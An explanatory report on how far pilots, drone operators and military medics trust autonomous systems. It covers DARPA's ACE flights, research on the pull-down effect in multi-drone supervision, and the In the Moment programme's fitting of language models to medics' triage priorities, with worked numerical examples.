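A system can try to correct how a pilot divides her attention instead of informing her about the software. Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an attention-calibration system in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. ACE partly funded the work. Pilots flew in live combat manoeuvres and did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without the system. The researchers measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust increased and workload fell.

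Pilots did better at their own jobs and found the work less demanding, which is what ACE was meant to achieve. Whether their extra trust was also better placed depends on when they looked at the software as well as how much. Suppose a dogfight lasts 100 seconds and the software needs watching in 20 of them, when it is close to the ground or another aircraft. Two imaginary attention systems could both halve the time a pilot spends checking:

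| | Time spent checking | Dangerous seconds she watches | Time left for her mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention system | 40 seconds, spread evenly | 8 of 20 | 60 seconds |
| System that directs her checks to the danger | 20 seconds | 20 of 20 | 80 seconds |
| System that only discourages checking | 20 seconds, spread evenly | 4 of 20 | 80 seconds |

Both systems give her 20 more seconds for the mission, so either could improve her task performance and reduce her workload. She might also report more trust with either. But the first makes her safer, while the second halves the chance that she is watching when something goes wrong. Smith and Schnell want pilots to monitor the software well enough to ensure safety, so they are aiming for the first system. Higher trust and better scores on non-flying tasks can't confirm that they achieved it, but researchers could do so by matching the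 gaze records to the moments when the software most needed watching.

The autonomy in the experiment was also simulated, with researchers making the agents appear to control the aircraft. This is a sensible way to study attention in a real jet without risking the pilot's life on experimental software, but it makes the trust result harder to interpret. If a safety pilot was flying, as is usual in the L-29, the supposed AI was about as trustworthy as a skilled human, and pilots who trusted it more were probably right to. But they might have trusted a much worse agent just as much. To find out, researchers would have to vary how well the agent flew and see whether pilots trusted it less when it flew badly.

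An attention system could still be valuable even if it left trust poorly calibrated. A pilot who looks up at every dangerous moment can step in even if she generally trusts the software too much or too little. For ACE's purposes, her ability to step in may matter more than her score on a trust scale.

The Air Force is less careful to distinguish calibrating trust from increasing it when it describes related work. In 2024 the Iowa laboratory took two L-29s to Edwards Air Force Base in California for 30 days, partly for a project called Have Fortitude. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, gives the project's aim as "developing trust in autonomy" for ACE. The project could meet that aim simply by making pilots more trusting.

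### The X-62A flights

ACE's best-known flights used a different aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly directly. The software first flew it under ACE in December 2022, as described in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA (2024) called the tests the first of their kind in the air.

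The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The two aircraft came within 610 metres of each other in nose-to-nose manoeuvres, according to Aerospace America. These results are good evidence that the software could fly a fighter safely in demanding conditions with a person ready to intervene. Officials would not say how often the AI won, so outsiders can't judge how well it fought.

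The lack of disengagements shows much less about trust. A safety pilot should be checking the software nearly all the time, while ACE's future pilot is supposed to be busy with something else. The safety pilot may let the AI continue because she trusts it, or because she is watching closely and knows she can stop it in time. Even if she distrusts it completely, she may have no reason to press the switch on a flight where it makes no serious mistake.

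In January 2023 the Test Pilot School used simulators to gauge how well pilots and AI agents were aligned, and DARPA said that trust-calibration flights in the X-62A would follow later that year. The results officials announced from the September dogfights concerned the flying rather than pilots' trust. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that the team sometimes changed the flight software within a day. Such quick changes are useful for engineers, but a pilot who had learned how one version behaved might have been flying with a different one the next day.

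More flights would help to establish how much trust the software deserves. Javorsek cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and he contrasts the car companies' fleets with the Air Force's one or two test aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of an airborne target over eight flights in 2026. Even if all 27 went perfectly, software that fails once in 20 attempts on average would have a one-in-four chance of completing that many without a failure.

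Javorsek proposed turning ordinary crewed aircraft into test aircraft and counting their hours per disengagement. The Air Force has since begun such conversions. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights by a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit, one of a group of converted jets, in which the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Each switch back to human control could provide a data point about reliance if someone also records why the pilot made it.

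The converted jets will serve a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which covers multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Its outgoing manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Highland is replacing him. The nine pilots in Highland's study each monitored the software of only one aircraft.

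## Supervising several uncrewed aircraft: how one failure affects trust in the rest

When one of several drones fails, the pilot supervising them has to decide whether to trust the others less. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes the same choice for a driver whose adaptive cruise control performs badly. Her trust is component-specific if she loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if she also loses trust in the car's other automated functions. Researchers call the resulting loss of trust in reliable machines the pull-down effect.

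The effect matters to the US Air Force because it plans to fly drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft alongside crewed fighters. An Air Force-funded study found the effect in students, but the Air Force's own research laboratory then looked for it in fighter pilots and did not find it.

### Students with one faulty drone

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled the vehicles in their photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could accept each label without seeing the photograph or look at it first for up to 2.5 seconds. The labels were always right for three of the drones. For the fourth, they were always right for some students but right only 70 per cent of the time for others. Some students learned each drone's accuracy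 beforehand and got feedback after every answer.

Students who had a faulty drone but no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Those with the information rated the faulty drone lower than the others, so their trust was better calibrated, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately.

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) gives a less encouraging account of what seems to be the same experiment or an early version of it. It reports that people with a faulty drone rated the three perfect drones as less trustworthy even when they had performance information. The two accounts could both be right if information helps people tell good drones from bad ones, but they still trust the good ones less than they would have if all four had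 worked.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons, who had led much of the research on pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, wanted to know whether the effect would appear outside the laboratory, among people who do this kind of work. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes the resulting study, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four drones on a mission to strike a ground target. Each pilot flew six scenarios, two in which all the drones worked perfectly and four in which one drone made an error.

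The drone's error was to lag behind in formation and then correct itself, according to *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a presentation by study team members Mator and Piper. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario the pilot chose one drone to make the strike, which served as a behavioural measure of trust. Pilots also rated their trust, their workload and the severity of the error on seven-point scales.

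The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when another drone made an error, but they reported a higher workload for the faulty drone. The researchers also varied whether the drones were all of one type or of two types, called Snake and Lion, because pilots might be less likely to generalise from one type to another. This made no detectable difference, which surprised Lyons, though he thought the scenario might have given pilots too little reason to care about the types.

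Dolan suggests that the pilots' expertise helped them judge each drone separately. This is plausible, but the study had no novices to compare them with, and the task differed from the students' in other ways. The pilots always found out which drone had made the error, either by spotting it or from the battle manager, while the students who trusted all four drones alike had no such help. A brief lag in formation is also a mild fault, and it is weak evidence of whether a drone will hit its target.

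The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the change in trust varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, a simple paired comparison with 13 pilots would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average drop of about 0.85 points. It would miss a real drop of half a point more often than not. Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and said the findings needed replication.

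### What it costs to judge the drones as a group

Suppose four drones each try to identify ten targets. Three get all ten right and the fourth gets four right, so their combined accuracy is 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent. An operator who expects 85 per cent accuracy from every drone trusts the three good ones too little and the bad one far too much. The term "pull-down" describes only the first error, where the bad drone's mistakes lower her trust in the good ones, but the good drones' accuracy also raises her trust in the bad one.

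Which error costs her more depends on how well she can do the job herself. If she accepts a drone's answer only when she thinks it is more likely to be right than her own, the results over the next 40 targets would be:

| Her own accuracy | Trusts every drone at 85% | Trusts each drone on its own record |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Accepts every answer: 34 right | Replaces only the fourth drone's answers: 30 + 8 = 38 right |
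| 90% | Replaces every answer: 36 right | Replaces only the fourth drone's answers: 30 + 9 = 39 right |

The less accurate operator relies too much on the bad drone, while the more accurate one relies too little on the good drones and does four times as much work by hand as she needs to.

She needs enough evidence to tell the drones apart, though. A drone that was right 85 per cent of the time would get four or fewer out of ten only about once in 700 sets of ten, so the fourth drone is almost certainly worse than the rest. She would know much less after one target each, because even if all four drones were right 85 per cent of the time, at least one would fail on its first target nearly half the time.

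### When one failure should lower trust in the rest

Drones that run the same software can share a fault. Brown et al., in an article published by Air University, anticipate combat aircraft whose skills can be copied from one to all the others, making training "a copy-and-paste operation". Copying the software also copies its faults. If one drone misidentifies trucks in snow because its software was never trained on such scenes, the others probably will too. An operator who blames only the drone she saw fail will then trust the rest too much.

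In the example above, the conclusion depends on whether the drones faced the same conditions. If all four flew over snow, a shared fault is very unlikely. Drones that were right only 40 per cent of the time would have about a one in a trillion chance of identifying 30 targets in a row correctly, so the fourth drone probably has a fault of its own, such as a dirty lens. But if only the fourth drone flew over snow, the others' perfect records elsewhere are weak evidence of how they would perform there.

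An operator who can't tell which explanation is right should lower her trust in the others part of the way:

Expected accuracy of the others over snow = P(shared fault) × 40% + P(fault in one drone) × 100%

If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, this comes to 70 per cent. Some pull-down is therefore sensible until she learns the cause. A study can call it an error only if people had good reason to think the fault was confined to one drone. Shaw acknowledges part of this problem, noting that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the machines' functions differ.

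Trust in the group makes even more sense for a swarm, in which each machine coordinates with its nearest neighbours. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports an online study in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it reached. People may have unfairly judged a swarm that still did its job, or they may have been reasonably cautious because it had fewer healthy members left if conditions got worse.

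### From distrust to micromanagement

An operator who distrusts a machine has more work to do, because she checks it, corrects it or does its job herself. Suppose she supervises four drones, one of them faulty, and each drone identifies one target a minute. If each check takes ten seconds, checking only the faulty drone takes ten seconds of every minute, while checking all four takes 40. With eight drones, checking them all would take 80 seconds, so she would have to skip some checks even if she did nothing else.

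Walliser and colleagues observed the start of this process. People with one inaccurate drone checked its software's labels more often and spent longer looking at the photographs. In the pilot study, higher trust was associated with lower workload. This doesn't show that trust reduced workload, because a faulty drone could have both lowered trust and created extra work.

Shaw tested the effect of higher stakes. Thirty people each commanded four drones against incoming enemies for seven minutes, while an autonomous partner commanded four more in a neighbouring zone. Everyone started with $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 for a poor score. People with more to lose intervened more often in the partner's zone and let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher.

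The scoring helps to explain why. A participant earned 50 points when the partner destroyed a "red" enemy in its own zone but only 30 for destroying it there herself, and lost 30 if it got through. If p is the partner's chance of destroying the enemy, and the participant never misses, intervening pays only when:

30 > 50p − 30(1 − p), or p < 0.75

The threshold is the same for the less valuable "orange" enemies. Someone who intervened when the partner would have succeeded nine times out of ten was working harder for fewer points. Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust and concludes that high stakes can lead operators to take on unnecessary work. However, people may also intervene more when they have more to lose, even if their trust in the partner has not changed.

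### Search and rescue with four or eight drones

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tracked trust, workload and performance together. Their 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, searched a simulated Houston for 20 tornado survivors and delivered supplies to them. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

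The system suggested flight paths, switching between good and poor ones every three minutes. A poor path might send a drone through smoke. Participants could accept or reject the paths with or without inspecting them first. They rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 by pressing a key, either when a prompt appeared or whenever their trust changed.

Participants accepted suggestions unread more often when their trust ratings were higher. But they inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 sets unread, so there is little evidence about when people trust such a system blindly. Trust did not correlate meaningfully with performance.

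Participants found 91 per cent of survivors with four drones and 83 per cent with eight. They reported a somewhat higher workload with eight, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their trust did not change. The eight-drone missions also covered nearly twice the area with the same number of survivors, so the larger number of drones may not have caused the drop in performance.

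Judging by the number of commands, people gave each drone less attention when they had more drones to supervise. They interacted with each drone 8.6 times per mission when they had four and 5.4 times when they had eight. Total interactions rose by only 25 per cent, from about 34 to 43, although the number of drones doubled. An operator supervising eight drones would struggle to watch all of them more closely after one failed.

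Participants in the study by Hartzler and colleagues rated a single source of suggestions rather than the individual drones, so the study did not test the pull-down effect. However, when a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones that followed.

### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used the same rating scale in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 non-pilots used a tablet to command four drones against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to decide whether each of five radar contacts was a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into one confidence score per contact, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some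 scores accurate and others misleading.

Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the scores were mostly accurate and 2.4 where they were mostly misleading, so participants adjusted their trust to the system's reliability. Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because a mission that began with three good scores and ended with two bad ones produced about as much trust as one with five good scores. But that mission also had more good scores than bad. A mission with two good scores followed by three bad ones would have separated the effects of order and average.

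They also measured heart rate with a wristband, looking for an objective sign of trust. They lost much of the data because of the simulator's metal shell and mistakes in the procedure, and could analyse heart rate only for the pilots. On a logarithmic scale, heart rate around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right differed from heart rate at other times by an average of 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to tell from a pilot's pulse whether she trusted the drones. Eye movements may be more useful. Scielzo and Lin cite a preliminary model by Gibbs and colleagues that used them to classify trust, and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme also tracked them.

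Scielzo and Lin warn that drones that fall short of expectations can cause distrust and extra workload, leading pilots to micromanage them and hurting the team's performance. They take this claim from earlier work, and their experiment didn't test it. Higher workload was associated with worse performance in only one of the four missions, perhaps because the extra task, avoiding hostile boats, was too easy.

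### What designers could change

Showing each drone's accuracy is the best-tested remedy, and Shaw's results suggest that it improves trust more than performance. Information can also raise trust without making people more selective about what they trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, people who learned the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more, but they trusted it equally whether the rate was low or high. Equal trust may have been right, because the system was equally reliable overall at both rates.

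Participants in Scielzo and Lin's study could use a tablet to see each drone's own sensor readings as well as the combined score. This could help a pilot find the one drone that was distorting the score, but the published results don't compare participants who opened the readings with those who didn't. Checking the readings also takes time, so a display that flags disagreement between drones might work better than one that leaves the pilot to look for it.

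Preparation before the mission may help too. In two other experiments by Shaw, each with 60 people playing a missile-defence game, calling the partner a teammate instead of a tool raised trust but not scores. A formal exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles raised both, compared with playing an unrelated game together. Each participant had only one partner, so the exercise might not work as well with four drones. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Development* reports a related recommendation from the Mitchell Institute that pilots learn how the drones' control laws work, just as they learn how their missiles work.

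None of these experiments tested explanations of faults, although the F-16 pilots' reactions to Auto GCAS errors had depended on whether they could work out the cause. With several drones, the most useful explanation would indicate whether the others are likely to fail in the same way. A pilot who sees "Camera damaged on drone four" has no reason to doubt the other three, but "poor recognition over snow" is a reason to doubt them all. Researchers could show each message to a different group of pilots after an identical error and check whether trust in the other drones falls only in the group that sees the snow message.

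## DARPA's In the Moment: fitting an AI to one person's decisions

In the drone experiments, a label was right or wrong, so researchers could check whether people trusted the drones that deserved it. In the Moment (ITM), a programme that DARPA announced in 2022, concerns decisions with no agreed right answer. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues give an example in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*. An Army medic has two patients. One set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from an abdominal wound. The bomb injured the other, whose arm is bleeding moderately. Some medics would treat the worse wound first, and others would treat the victim first. DARPA wants to know whether a medic would be more willing to hand such decisions to an AI that makes them as she would.

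The method has five steps:

1. Researchers present a medic with triage dilemmas on which experts disagree.
2. From her choices, they estimate her decision-making attributes, meaning measurable tendencies such as favouring her own unit.
3. Engineers set a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a similar profile.
4. Researchers score how closely the AI's decisions match hers.
5. The medic sees the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and says how far she trusts each and which she would delegate to.

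DARPA hired the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax to build the AI decision-makers, and a separate contractor, CACI, to run the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy and bring in advisers on ethics and law.

### Estimating a medic's attributes

The main evaluation used four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define roughly as follows:

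| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far she ranks them by their connection to her own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far she looks for more casualties instead of treating those she has found |

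A medic can't report her own score on these, so researchers infer it from "probes", short situations that each force a choice bearing on one attribute. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams did this. The team estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, which was impractical, so it used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next.

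To make the most of so few answers, the team turned them into a probability distribution using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on the scale at each observed answer and adds the bumps together. A medic who usually but not always favours the option that saves the most lives gets a tall peak near one end and a low one elsewhere. Two medics with the same average can therefore have different profiles if one always makes moderate choices and the other swings between extremes.

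The procedure assumes that the attribute is a stable trait and that the medic's choices vary around it. With six probes, it is hard to tell a changeable medic from a consistent one who misread a question.

### Steering with prompts

The simpler way to fit a language model to a profile is to describe the profile in the model's prompt, the written instruction it receives before the question. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using 62 triage scenarios that covered six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (an earlier attribute similar to merit focus). For each attribute, they wrote one prompt describing a person who is high in it and another describing a person who is low in it.

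Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also tried a voting scheme. They ran each scenario five times with a prompt for the target and five times with a prompt for its opposite, then subtracted each option's votes under the opposite prompt from its votes under the target prompt. For example, if the target is high fairness and option A gets three of the five high-fairness votes and one of the five low-fairness votes, it scores 3 − 1 = 2. Option B gets the remaining votes and scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the system picks A.

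The best of their models, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the option matching a high target 49 per cent of the time without steering, 80 per cent with a prompt, and 83 per cent with a prompt and voting. For low targets, the figures were 51, 76 and 86 per cent. Another model, Falcon, hardly responded to steering. All these models are small and date from 2023, but in *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) found that four newer ones, the largest with 70 billion parameters, still matched the target only 66 to 75 per cent of the time with prompts alone.

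The unsteered models scored about 50 per cent because they make the same choice whichever target profile they are scored against. In a two-way dilemma, that choice matches either the high target or the low one, so the score averages 50 per cent across the two. These scores therefore don't mean that the models were guessing.

### Steering with scores

A prompt that says "high" or "low" is too coarse for a medic who leans only slightly towards her own unit. Kitware therefore developed a second method, regression, in which the language model predicts a number. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, set it out in full, though they tested it on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers instead of battlefield triage. The model reads a definition of the attribute and five similar cases with their scores. It then writes a short reason and scores every option in the new case.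 The model never picks an option itself. A formula picks the one whose scores lie closest to the target:

Distance = √[(score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …]

with one term for each attribute.

Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues applied the method to a dilemma in which an Army medic is treating casualties after an attack on a remote base, under rules that require her to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. Patient A is a soldier from her unit with substantial internal injuries. Patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The unsteered model's response cites the rules and selects B for treatment.

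The steered model has a target of 90 out of 100 for affiliation. It scores treating A at 100 and treating B at 0. With a single attribute, the distance is just the difference between score and target:

Treat A: 100 − 90 = 10

Treat B: 90 − 0 = 90

The formula picks A, and the model's output gives A's closer group affiliation as the reason. If the engineers lowered the target to 40 and the scores stayed the same, the distances would be 60 and 40, and the formula would send the medic to B.

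Anyone who doubts the decision can check which score produced it. The engineers can reuse the scores for a different medic by changing only the target. In tests by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, regression improved the average match with the target by 31 per cent over the unsteered model.

However, picking the nearest option can turn a mild preference into an absolute one. In the dilemma above, every target over 50 gives the same answer. Suppose a medic's true score is 60 because she favours her own soldiers in six out of ten such dilemmas. If the options always scored 100 and 0, a model with a target of 60 would favour her soldiers in all ten. Less extreme options would reduce the problem, but they may not exist on a battlefield.

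Attributes can also favour different choices. If a soldier from the medic's unit causes a crash that injures both him and a stranger, treating the soldier scores 100 for affiliation and 0 for merit, and treating the stranger scores the reverse. For a medic with targets of 90 for affiliation and 60 for merit, the distances are √(10² + 60²) ≈ 61 for the soldier and √(90² + 40²) ≈ 98 for the stranger, so the model chooses to treat the soldier. The formula weights both attributes equally, although the medic might think merit hardly matters in an accident. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later version that also predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case.

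### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues compare a medic's profile with an AI's by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Here is a simplified case, in which a medic treats her own unit's casualty first in eight out of ten dilemmas:

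| AI | Own unit first | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to her | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Unsteered | 5 of 10 | 0.07 |
| Fitted to her opposite | 2 of 10 | 0.28 |

A divergence of zero doesn't guarantee that the AI makes the same decisions as the medic. She might make her two exceptions for a child and a prisoner, while the AI makes its two for other patients. Their profiles would then be identical, but they would disagree on four of the ten dilemmas. If she cares most about her two exceptions, the AI might dismay her despite its perfect score.

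### What the military medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division and analysed results for 64. Most recruits were combat medics, and the rest were mainly nurses, physician assistants and emergency medical technicians. The team assessed each person's attributes and chose the most and least similar AI profiles from those available. Each participant then saw decisions by an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and an unsteered baseline, and rated their trust in each.

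People trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the AI matched a single attribute and .23 when it matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings (.22² ≈ .05). The rest came from other factors, including how trusting each person was to begin with and how they used the rating scale. Noisy estimates of people's attributes would weaken the measured correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

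The choices look much more decisive. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. There were 256 such choices, four per person. Even if each person's four choices were so alike that they should count as one, the margin of error would be only about nine percentage points.

Alignment can correlate weakly with people's ratings of an AI even when most of them pick the aligned AI in a forced choice. Suppose one medic rates the aligned AI 4.5 and the baseline 4.3, while a more sceptical colleague rates them 2.5 and 2.3. Nearly all the variation in these ratings is between the two medics, so alignment explains very little of it. Yet both would choose the aligned AI every time. A forced choice detects a small, consistent preference but doesn't measure how strong it is.

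McVay and colleagues also report that the odds of preferring the aligned AI rose by a factor of 2.75 for each unit of alignment. For a medic otherwise equally likely to pick either AI, one more unit would raise the chance of picking the aligned one to 73 per cent (2.75 ÷ 3.75). The researchers don't state the unit, though. The effect is moderate if one unit spans the whole scale from no match to a perfect one, but large if it is the typical difference between two AIs.

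The forced choice also left out an option that a real medic would have, delegating to neither. This omission is easy to overlook, as Kitware's own accounts of the programme's second phase show. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the goal as raising the preference for aligned over baseline AI from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. The evaluation met the first goal but didn't test the second, since a medic who would never let software choose her patients could still have picked the aligned AI all four times.

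*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* is a contractor's account of its own product, and two of the eight researchers behind the evaluation also work for Kitware. The programme's claim has since appeared in an academic paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, which the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published online on 28 October 2025. The paper states the finding in its title and starts from the same premise, that experts will disagree about such decisions.

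### Weaker results from smaller tests

The programme's tests did not always show a link between alignment and trust. Cohn and colleagues report a test with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and civilian paramedics. It used two other attributes, how much priority a person gives to saving the most lives and how much priority to patients' quality of life afterwards. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

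The team concluded that it had used too few probes and that participants had often been unsure what the trade-off was. For its next study it added a score showing how severe each patient's injuries were. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. After the team devised a new way of scoring attributes, which compares a person's answers with those of a reference group, alignment predicted them for both.

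These changes may improve the measurement. But a team that changes its scoring after a disappointing result can find a link by chance, so the new method needs testing on new participants. The added severity scores also made the medical facts clearer than they would be in a field hospital. A medic who can't tell how badly someone is hurt may not recognise that an AI shares her priorities.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler idea of alignment on 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants chose between casualties in four scenarios. They then saw a synthetic decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in similar scenarios, with details changed to make the resemblance less obvious.

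Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87. Its correlation with trust was .22 among the 45 participants from Amazon's crowdworking site and .15 among the 218 from Reddit, so it accounted for about 5 and 2 per cent of the variation in trust. Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, which covered both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and whether it shared the participant's approach. Someone who noticed the agreement would have scored higher on "trust" just by reporting it.

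One group could read the AI's explanations by pressing a button, another saw them automatically and a third got none. Compared with having a button, having no explanation lowered trust by 0.45 on the model's scale when the AI disagreed with the participant and by 0.11 when it agreed. These estimates suggest that explanations helped more when people disagreed with the AI, although Smith and colleagues conclude that they helped most when people already agreed with it. Neither the difference between these two effects nor the general effect of explanations was statistically significant, so the pilot supports no firm conclusion about explanations.

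### From questionnaires to virtual reality and British medics

All these results depend on people's answers to written dilemmas, and people may act differently with casualties in front of them. A medic may write that she would treat a patient under fire, but take cover when it happens. McVay and colleagues therefore had people triage casualties in an open virtual-reality scene. They report that the attribute assessments predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients for urgency and how they reacted to a threat. They give no figures for how accurate these predictions were, and a prediction only slightly better than chance would be a poor reason to let an AI act on someone's behalf.

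The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA tried the method with British medics in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a UK government news story from March 2026, describes the trials. ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment as one of the participants. The trials measured merit focus, affiliation focus and the priority that medics gave to the quality and quantity of life, first with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed a lead medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI, set either to match them or not to. Dstl has published no results, but it says they will inform its research on human-AI teams.

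DARPA had planned similar blinding from the start. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek said that triage professionals would not know whether each set of decisions came from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm or a human. This is good experimental practice because it keeps people's opinions of AI in general from distorting their judgement of the decisions.

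It also means that the participants never decided whether to trust an AI, whereas every user in service would know they were dealing with one. A medic might delegate to an experienced colleague who shares her priorities but refuse once she learns that the colleague is software. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray, who found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and by Candrian and Scherer, who found that people delegated more readily to an AI than to a person. To find out which finding applies to medics, researchers could tell half of them the truth beforehand and compare the two groups.

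### Extending the method to cyber defence

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and has added cyber security, according to Kitware. Network defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping the system running). If an intruder may be inside a logistics server, one commander might disconnect it at once to protect the data, while another might leave it running because units need the supplies. At night, an AI fitted to either commander could act faster than a person. Kitware is testing such agents in simulated networks.

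There is little evidence yet that the method works in other settings. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, apply related techniques to choosing insurance and describe their use in new settings as underexplored. Cyber defence also depends more on facts that someone can check later. Two commanders may differ in their values, but one may also be wrong about whether there is an intruder, and matching an AI to that commander would not make it better at detecting one.

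### Whether the trust is deserved

The same difficulty applies to triage. The evaluation shows that people tend to trust a decision-maker who decides as they do, but not that the decision-maker deserves that trust, since people with poor judgement would presumably also trust an AI that shared it. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents the alignment score as a method for establishing "appropriate trust", and Cohn and colleagues go further by using the score as their measure of trustworthiness. That makes a well-matched AI trustworthy by definition, so no experiment could show that it doesn't deserve trust.

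DARPA replies that these dilemmas have no right answer to check the AI against. Turek compares them with medical images in which radiologists disagree about the edge of an organ. If an algorithm's boundary falls within the range of those drawn by experts, researchers call its performance comparable to a human's. ITM would likewise compare an algorithm's decisions with those of trusted medics.

This is a good reply for choices that depend on values. A medic who has to leave her post would sensibly hand over to a deputy with the same priorities, and nobody would accuse her of over-trusting him. But the comparison with radiology is imperfect, because an organ has a real edge and the spread of expert opinion shows roughly where it is, while the spread of medics' views on merit shows only that they disagree. ITM also fits the AI to one person, whose views may be at the far end of the range. DARPA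 could use the range as a limit by refusing to fit an AI to a profile that no trusted expert shares.

A dilemma with no single right answer can still have wrong ones, and most triage also involves questions of fact, such as which patient will die first without help. Suppose that in 80 of 100 cases any competent medic would agree on whom to treat, and that the other 20 turn on values. A medic has two AIs to choose from:

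| | Clear cases decided correctly | Value cases decided as she would | Total she would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with her values | 68 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 88 |
| AI with better medical judgement | 79 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 91 |

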